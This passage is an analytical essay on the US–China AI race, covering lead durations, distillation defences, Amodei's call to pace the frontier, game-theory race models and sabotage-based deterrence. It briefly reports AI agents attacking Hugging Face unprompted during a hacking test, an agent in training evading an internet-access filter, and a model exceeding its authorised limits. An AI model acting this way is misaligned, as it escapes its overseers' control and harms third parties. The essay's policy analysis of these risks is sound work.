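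Abiri cites the evidence of rapid spread to argue against dropping safety rules for the sake of speed. He argues that doing so makes sense only if a burst of speed can produce a lasting lead. Those who believe it can cite the cost of data centres, the controls on chip exports, and the difficulty of getting customers to leave products they already use. Abiri replies that the gap has closed despite these barriers. On MMLU, a test of exam questions, the best American model was 17.5 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one at the end of 2023 and 0.3 points ahead a year later.

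This figure is weak evidence because nobody can score above 100%. As both countries' models approach the top of a test, the gap in scores shrinks even if the lag in months stays the same. The fall in costs is better evidence. DeepSeek reportedly trained its model for $6 million when American competitors were spending about $100 million, although Abiri adds that its total development costs were probably much higher. He also accepts that giving up safety rules might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. His argument therefore depends on both how quickly rivals catch up and how much a state could do before they did.

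### Whether one step ahead is enough

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that, at some level, an AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone with a weaker one, including a rival just one level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a decisive advantage may instead require a large gap. For example, level 30 might be decisive against level 15 but not against level 29.

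By the time someone builds an AI that could overwhelm today's armies, armies might have improved enough to withstand it. A rival one level behind would have an AI nearly as good as the leader's at patching software, looking for intruders and designing countermeasures.

Their numbers are only illustrative, but they show how long a lead might have to be. Suppose each level is a doubling of capability. A gap of 15 levels would then require a five-year lead if capability doubles every four months, or a 15-month lead if it doubles every month. Even 15 months is much longer than the lead the United States seems to have now.

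The argument is less convincing where capability arrives suddenly. Pilz and colleagues note that performance tends to improve smoothly while new abilities can appear abruptly. If one more advance let a state find submarines it couldn't find before, a rival just behind might understand the danger but have no time to build quieter submarines.

An intelligence explosion might also carry the leader through many levels before the rival could respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI. That may be true, but it gives the leader a reason to fear its own lead without showing that the rival would catch up.

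### Whether secrecy and security can slow the spread

People who think a lead can last reasonably reply that most of these channels are open by choice. Companies could publish less, guard their weights better and keep their best models to themselves. They have begun to do some of this, with mixed results so far.

Keeping the best model private does less good if outsiders can distill slightly weaker ones that are for sale. Withholding Mythos from the public stopped outsiders from distilling it, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3 still nearly matched it at developing attacks on software flaws. Anthropic says that Z.ai had distilled cyber skills from other American models. According to CNN Chile, Z.ai tried to copy the newer Claude Fable 5, found that its safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude and another company's model.

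The defences against distillation have improved. In October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated that new methods had cut the data that distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts and said its filters wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. These are Anthropic's own early figures. A 90% cut to the 151 million exchanges it attributed to Alibaba would still leave about 15 million, nearly as many as in the whole February accusation. Anthropic expects distillers and defenders to keep adapting to each other indefinitely, and says it hasn't yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the new defences.

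Distillers can also switch to another company's models. DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The article's sources are anonymous, and nobody has verified the claim. If it is true, American companies can protect their lead only by all defending their models at about the same time. Each would have to give up paying customers to do so, and Anthropic says it has already turned away significant revenue.

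Better defences would not stop costs from falling or Chinese researchers from making their own discoveries. If the United States closed the other channels, the lag might grow from a few months towards the two years that the difference in investment suggests. China could then shorten it again by spending more.

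## The view that a lead buys useful time

Some people expect rivals to catch up but still want a lead for the time it would give its holder. While only one side has a dangerous capability, that side can work on making its AI safer, strengthen the systems that the capability threatens, and negotiate with a rival that is still behind.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, developed a version of this idea about terrorists. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she accepts that AI may soon help a small group make a biological weapon or hack a power grid. One proposal is to keep such models away from these groups indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and building safeguards into the models. Toner thinks this can't work for long because any fixed level of capability gets cheaper every year.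 She compares it to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains a little uranium.

She would rather treat the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The buffer begins when experts can clearly forecast the capability and ends when models with it are widely available. In that time a government could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, help critical infrastructure companies rework their security, and plan how the economy would recover from a large cyberattack. Much of this doesn't require AI. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already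 urged governments to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread, in addition to trying to control its spread.

Companies can lengthen a buffer by waiting longer to release open-weight models, and better testing can start it sooner by giving an earlier warning. Toner argued that the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to providing that help.

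The buffer is shorter against a rival state. Toner notes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government with its own data centres doesn't have to wait for that, though a terrorist may. If China trails by about half a year, a two-year programme to rebuild the security of power grids might be finished before terrorists have the capability to attack them, but 18 months after the Chinese army does.

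Toner accepts that the buffers may sometimes be too short. Someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking, and several new threats could arrive at once. She also limits the argument to misuse. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against loss of control, because societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

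### Amodei's extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, though not to stop, to give safety work time to keep up. His first reason was that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer. His second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills, though nobody had told them to attack it. Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

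Amodei thinks that slowing down AI development made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023. The models of that time could barely act coherently on their own or deceive anyone, so studying their safety would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, which gives researchers something to study. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

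His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-level access so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

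The second step could give China the lead, so Amodei proposes slowing down only by as much as the American lead allows. If American companies are six months ahead, they could delay by up to six months. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes how Amodei would gain more time. Besides the chip controls he has long supported, he wants to stop smuggling and remote use of foreign data centres, and to protect model weights from theft. He believes this could widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

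The lead may be too short, or come too late, for the delay Amodei wants. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, about half of the shorter delay he wants. In a policy paper earlier in 2026, Anthropic hoped that democracies could secure a "commanding lead" by 2028. The Decoder reports that Anthropic expected a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped distillation. A lead that long would cover the extra year or two, but the swarm that Amodei worries about could arrive in 2027, so the slowdown would have to begin before the lead that is supposed to make it safe is in place.

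The United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down if China slowed down too. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to save effort. They copy American models and methods, and buy similar training data more cheaply. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help, which they can get only while another company is ahead of them, they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies released new models more slowly, Chinese ones would have less to follow. ChinaTalk thinks limits on American computing power would still shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it. Parrack (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* He argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a slowdown in research wouldn't remove it. Both arguments become weaker if chip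 controls fail.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds a contradiction in Amodei's position. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China he seems to assume that AI will obey whichever government owns it. The passage Bauschard quotes partly answers this objection. In it, Amodei says that Chinese projects might fail to align their AI, and that if they succeeded, they could dominate democracies with weapons such as drones. Bauschard makes a stronger point when he asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination. If it wouldn't, the United States could slow down by more than its lead without being dominated militarily.

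### How the size of a lead affects caution

The argument so far assumes that a leader with time to be careful will be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of when that would be true.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

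When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety is

s = Δ / e

where Δ is how far the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's. If this comes to more than 1, the leader is completely safe.

To see why, suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.6. The runner-up could still win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but its AI would then have about a 30% chance of working. If it lets the leader win, there is a 60% chance of a success that it values half as much as its own, which is also worth 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader took any more precautions, the runner-up would do better by cutting its safety and winning, so the leader stops at 0.6. With enmity of 1, the leader's safety would be 0.3, and with no lead it would be zero.

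The paper also calculates the average risk of disaster across the leads that chance might produce. For two teams, with μ set to 1, its formula gives 67% when enmity is 1 and 42% when enmity is 0.5. With five teams, the risks rise to 83% and 67%, because the top two of five teams are likely to be closer together than two teams on their own.

This supports people who fear a close race more than a lopsided one. Amodei told ChinaTalk in an earlier interview that export controls and concern about racing "aren't really opposed", because he worried about a race between equals. But safety depends on enmity as well as on the lead, and some ways of extending a lead increase enmity. If chip controls widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and raised enmity from 0.4 to 0.6, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5. Enmity could realistically rise, given that the Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold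 War playbook", according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

The percentages are not forecasts. In the model, each team chooses its precautions once and knows how to take them, whereas Amodei wants time because nobody yet knows how to align a very capable AI. The leader also has to know that it is ahead. If each team knew only its own capability, the risk at an enmity of 0.5 would be 56% instead of 42%. But if neither team knew even its own capability, the risk would be zero, because neither could tell whether cutting corners was worth the danger. Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that information about capabilities can itself be dangerous.

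### Reducing a risk or postponing it

An example with invented numbers shows what a lead has to achieve. Suppose two rivals with equally capable AI face a one-off 10% risk of catastrophe, and one of them could first gain a three-year lead.

| Case | Risk once the rival catches up | Separate risk from pursuing the lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lead | 10% | None | 10% |
| Lead, but nothing changes | 10%, three years later | None | 10% |
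| Lead used for safeguards | 6% | 3% | 8.8% |
| Lead used for safeguards, more dangerous race | 6% | 5% | 10.7% |

In the second case, the lead only postpones the danger. In the third, the leader uses the three years to build safeguards that cut the later risk to 6%, but pursuing the lead adds a separate 3% risk. This might come from an accident caused by haste, or from an attack by a rival that, as Bauschard warns, sees its chance closing. The probability of avoiding both dangers is 0.97 × 0.94, or about 91.2%, so the total risk is about 8.8%. If pursuing the lead adds 5% instead, the total is 10.7%, and the world would have been safer without the lead. The lead leaves the total risk unchanged when pursuing it adds about 4.3%.

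A lead of months leaves much less room for error than a lead of three years. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is nowhere near that long. Suppose he is right and safety research would need eight years to reduce the risk from 10% to 2% at a steady rate. A six-month lead would then reduce it only to 9.5%, and pursuing the lead would do more harm than good if it added a risk of more than about 0.6%. Amodei's position requires safety research to progress faster, so that the first year or two removes much of the danger. Nobody has solved alignment before, so there is no record to use in estimating how long it takes.

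### What laboratories did with their time in 2026

The main objection is that a leader who thinks a rival is close behind will use the lead to go faster. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". Someone who thinks this way will never see a good time to slow down. WYSO reports that Trump described the calls for his administration to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead.

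In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy adopts the idea that a company can use a lead to make time for safety, but it also confirms part of the objection to that idea, because a company in a close race does not have to stop.

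Companies paused some work after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced in August that for two weeks it had suspended the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its newest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

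Two weeks is about a fourteenth of a lead of six to seven months, so OpenAI gave up little. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic released a new model the day after announcing its own pause. The two weeks also don't seem to have been enough. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a broader pause covering all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools. It set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

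Companies in fierce competition stopped work and withheld a product, so the strong form of the objection is wrong. But most of these pauses came after accidents had made the danger of going ahead obvious. They are poor evidence that a company would give up months of progress before anything had gone wrong.

It is also harder for a single company to slow down than for its country. The United States may be half a year ahead of China, but OpenAI has no such lead over Anthropic, and a company that pauses alone loses customers to domestic competitors. In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, American companies that agreed on a common pace would act more like one team, which lowers the risk. Amodei's second step is meant to achieve this. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, doubts that the industry should police itself. In *Who Should Pace the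 Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing the race. Whatever Amodei's motives, a common speed limit would tend to keep the companies in their current order.

By November Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the pace of the frontier, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He reported that outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

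### Negotiating while ahead

A state with a lead can offer to share or limit a capability its rival lacks. But the rival has less reason to accept limits if it expects to catch up within a year, and the United States failed to get an agreement on international control even when it had a monopoly on atomic weapons in the 1940s.

Amodei has modest hopes for an agreement with China. Kumari explains that Amodei would accept one only if each side could reliably verify it, or if it were narrow enough that cheating wouldn't bring a decisive military advantage. The easiest kind would ban certain dangerous uses of AI. More ambitious agreements would include testing models for acute risks, setting up a global standards body, or limiting how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei thinks a deal to slow AI development as a whole would be much harder, because each side could gain so much by breaking it.

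Amodei also wants to keep restricting China's access to chips during the talks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told WYSO that the obvious question in Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like with a country that was limiting China's access to advanced computing. It isn't clear what China would get in return for its restraint. Washington might answer that it has chips to trade, but Amodei would keep the controls in place while seeking coordination.

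Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. The pause would use up some of the lead before the talks began, in exchange for credibility. It is hard to know in advance whether Chinese leaders would see a pause as a sign of good faith or as an opportunity.

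On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the US government announced that Washington and Beijing had agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. In a footnote to his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei praises the incident hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation, but he doesn't make clear whether the two sides had met by then. The hotline could help them contain an accident that had already started, but neither it nor the dialogue limits how fast either country develops AI.

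## The view that pursuing a lead makes war and accidents more likely

The last of the four views is that trying to get ahead in AI is dangerous whether or not anyone succeeds, because it frightens rivals and rushes engineers. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in an American race with China to superintelligence. The United States could lose the race, it could provoke a war, or people could lose control of the AI.

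The argument that the United States might lose a race is the weakest of these on its own, because a country that stays out of a race can be overtaken too. It is stronger if China isn't racing yet, as Rendall and colleagues suspect. An American push might then provoke a Chinese effort that would otherwise not have happened, and the United States might lose a race it had started.

A race could lead to war in several ways. Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a state that is losing ground might automate the decision to launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation, known as the "dead hand". AI also makes it harder to tell who would win. A secret cyberattack could cripple one side's systems before a confrontation without its generals knowing, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. Taiwan makes a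 large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would also give the United States and China another reason to fight over it.

A race makes loss of control more likely because developers can build powerful AI faster and more easily if they don't worry about safety. It also leaves less time for safety research, draws people away from it and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. Even developers who try to be responsible will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may decide for everyone. If five laboratories could each build a dangerous system, and each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 41%. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 projects to build human-level AI in 37 countries, though few of those projects could afford to train a frontier model.

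*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that officials who fear losing an AI race might accept a chance of disaster above 10%. It compares this with the first atomic test, which some Manhattan Project scientists feared might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of that at three in a million.

Aschenbrenner would reply that a healthy lead solves this problem, because the leader can "cash in" part of that lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues answer that his plan requires China to wait quietly while the United States builds superintelligence, and requires the US government to care about safety once it is ahead. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration.

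### When the case for racing defeats itself

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as humans. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against such programmes in *The Manhattan Trap*. They start from the supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They then ask what those governments would do.

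China's leaders would see an American project to build superintelligence as a threat to their country's survival, and might attack its data centres and chip factories before it was finished. The Americans could try to hide the project, but it would need so much electricity and so many chips and researchers that they would probably fail. China might hold back if its leaders hadn't grasped what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

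If Chinese spies can steal the results of American research, China keeps up and the United States gains little by racing. But security good enough to stop them would give China more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman apply similar reasoning to loss of control. They argue, as *Against racing to AGI* does, that progress fast enough to give a decisive advantage would make the AI harder to control. If the United States did keep control of a system that could defeat any army, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans. This would make a coup much easier, even though the country had joined the race to protect democracy.

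Many people think of an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs, where higher numbers are better:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
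| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11%. An agreement could therefore work even if inspections were far from perfect.

The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for winning alone. A government that was fairly confident in its engineers might put it at 9, and would then hold back only if it were more than 50% sure that China would too. If it put the payoff above 10, it would always race. People who expect a democratic victory to turn out well would choose a high number, so the argument works only against those who accept that winning would be very dangerous.

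A government may race even if it accepts the danger. In another of the paper's examples, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead.

Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about inspections because the data centres would be visible from space and a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI. The point about visibility still seems right, unless developers learn to spread training over many small sites. The distinction from civilian AI looks more doubtful in 2026. Anthropic sells Claude to the public and also uses it for its own AI research, so an inspector would have to tell those uses apart. Other researchers also think cooperation could be in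 each state's interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Root finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment to a game-theory model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

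### Why a weakening state might attack first

An American president could promise never to use superintelligence against China, but China could not enforce that promise once the United States had superintelligence.

War destroys lives and wealth, so two rational states should both prefer some deal to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that one reason they sometimes fight anyway is that a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In 2006 Robert Powell showed that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war this way even when both sides know everything about each other.

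Suppose a declining state and a rising state have to divide benefits worth 100 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes everything in both periods and each side loses 20 from the war. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war in the first period, but only a 20% chance later.

Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to the declining state. If the declining state waits, it can get at most 100 from the rising state in the first period. In the second period, the rising state has to offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0. Waiting is therefore worth at most 100, so the declining state attacks.

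The rising state expects to get only 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40 from the war, so both states would gain if the declining state took 130 of the total and the rising state took 70. But 30 of the 130 would have to come in the second period, when the rising state could refuse to hand it over. The speed of the shift also matters. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 50%, it could still get 30 in the second period. Waiting could then be worth 130, and the declining state would not need to attack.

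Now suppose that both states have nuclear weapons, and that the declining state would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If attacking carries a 10% chance of nuclear war, the attack is worth 120 − 100 = 20, and waiting is much better. Even a 3% chance would deter the declining state from attacking. It also has less to fear from waiting, because its nuclear weapons can still protect its most important interests after its army becomes the weaker one.

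AI could change the answer again if it threatened those weapons. Suppose the declining state thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival will use an AI lead to disarm and subjugate it, and also counts this as a loss of 1,000.

| | Attack now | Wait, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional war | 120 | 100 |
| 10% chance of nuclear war | 20 | 100 |
| Same, with a 30% chance of later subjugation | 20 | −200 |

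The last row assumes that an attack would eliminate the danger of subjugation. In that case, the declining state does better by attacking whenever it thinks the chance of subjugation is above 8%. If an attack would only halve the danger, the threshold rises to 16%. The decision depends on what the declining state's leaders believe about AI, and they may be wrong.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

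Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the fear of preventive attack to keep the peace. If a state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and since every state would expect this, none would try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

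Sabotage could begin quietly. Once spies had learned what a rival was doing, insiders might tamper with its training data, or hackers might damage a training run so that the finished model was disappointing. If this failed, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would come later, followed by threats to targets unrelated to AI. A state could bury its data centre, but hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building it might take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars.

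To reduce the chance of an accidental war, they want states to say in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them. They also want states to agree not to fortify the data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and they hope states will use it to develop ways of checking on each other.

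MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that would be obvious to everyone. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike first, in response to research it could only partly see.

David Abecassis examines this difficulty in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hendrycks suggests drawing the red line at thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human help. He thinks this research would take months to produce a superintelligence and that spies could discover it. Abecassis replies that the process might move too fast for anyone to respond. A state could also approach the line in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose steeply during 2026, which shows how this might look, since it is hard to say when a rival should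 have acted.

Abecassis also argues that the plan for inspections is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspectors. But without inspectors, a state may be unable to tell whether its rival has crossed the line, so its threat of sabotage isn't credible.

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would stop a project anyway. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers monitor their training closely and can go back to a saved copy. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed the projects down. A state that expects to dominate the world won't give up because of a delay. Its rivals would have to threaten something worse, such as a wider war, and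 MAIM would then lose much of its appeal as a limited response. Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A limit there would be easier to monitor, but it would also delay some of AI's benefits.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one state could gain a decisive advantage in AI. If it couldn't, its rivals would have little reason to risk a war by attacking its data centres. In a reply published by AI Frontiers, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that fully automated AI research differs from today's AI-assisted research and is the most plausible path to dominance. They add that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They are right about the promise, which is another example of the commitment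 problem. But the claim that fully automated research would produce such a sudden advantage is still a forecast.

*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's later review of the debate, presents MAIM as a prediction that countries will forcibly stop their rivals from racing to superintelligence. If that prediction is right, one might expect countries to be making threats already, and Abecassis wonders why they have gone no further than export controls. They may be sabotaging rivals in secret, or they may not think superintelligence is close, but the lack of open threats counts against the claim that MAIM is already in force.

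Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, also published a critical commentary on MAIM, and two of them have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry better able to withstand an attack.

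Protecting AI projects from attack is nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, which is to keep them vulnerable. The right choice depends on what the projects can achieve. If one of them could give its owner control of the world, protecting it would alarm rivals, as a missile shield would. Otherwise, protection would just give rivals less reason to attack.

### Whether a nuclear power would attack another over AI

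There are good reasons to think a preventive war over AI is unlikely. In a 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash study what makes preventive wars more or less likely and apply this to AI. Drawing on this work, Rendall and colleagues concede that it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that leaders without direct experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, and that an attack might not destroy the rival's AI programme.

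History gives this some support. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It decided not to, although China had no bomb to retaliate with and the danger was much easier to understand than that of superintelligence. A president would find it harder to justify bombing a nuclear power's data centres because of what its software might do next year.

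But the reluctance might not last. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, because leaders would then have the evidence they lack now. The newsletter Import AI sums up the RAND research by saying that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Advisers who convince leaders that AI may soon transform the balance of power could therefore make an attack more likely, but saying nothing would leave those leaders unprepared.

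Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI in which players who had fallen behind regularly resorted to military conflict. This is weak evidence about real governments, because the players accepted the game's premise that AI will be decisive, and real leaders may not accept it.

Experts also disagree about whether the fear would be justified. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of RAND essays, Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. A government that believed him would have far less reason to attack. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that faster AI development could make relations between states more stable, while Miles Brundage thinks that unrestrained competition risks disaster.

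A deliberate strike on data centres therefore seems unlikely while leaders doubt that AI will be decisive. Hidden sabotage is more likely, because it costs less and the attacker can deny it. A race could also make war more likely without anyone choosing a preventive war, for example if a crisis over Taiwan began for other reasons and each side thought its position in AI was about to get worse.

### Whether China is racing

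In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrated on using AI throughout the economy, with a target of over 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. A country can pursue both goals without trying to build a superintelligence before anyone else and use it to dominate its rivals.

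American observers disagree sharply about China's aims. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes some who are sure China is determined to beat the United States at the frontier, and others who insist it mainly wants to use existing technology and copy American advances when they appear.

Rendall and colleagues lean towards the second reading. They see no public signs that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit when politicians believe that regulation would help China. Washington has also allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under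 certain conditions, which isn't consistent with a race for survival.

NIPP, a hawkish American defence think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in AI models and hardware, and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up. Abecassis also thinks China clearly intends to equal or surpass the United States in science and technology, and doubts that either country would accept being second.

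The behaviour of Chinese companies fits both readings. A company might distil American models because it wants a cheap product or because it hopes to overtake their makers. The shortage of advanced chips makes China's intentions even harder to judge, because it would prevent an all-out race even if Chinese leaders wanted one. The release of open-weight models is somewhat better evidence, because a government that expected a model to give it control of the world would be unlikely to let its rivals download it. However, China gives up less by publishing models that are months behind the frontier.

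China clearly wants to be a leading AI power, but there is little public evidence of a state programme to reach superintelligence first. That could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" also gives Chinese planners an obvious reason to want China to reach superintelligence first.

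Rendall and colleagues recommend that if a country learns how to keep advanced AI under control, it should share the method with its rivals, because nobody gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. This would make sense on either reading of China's aims. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a method for making AI obey would probably also make a rival's military AI more useful. Governments would have to choose which methods to share, and would probably find it easiest to agree on those that prevent accidents without making weapons more effective.

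## How long earlier military leads lasted and how they were used

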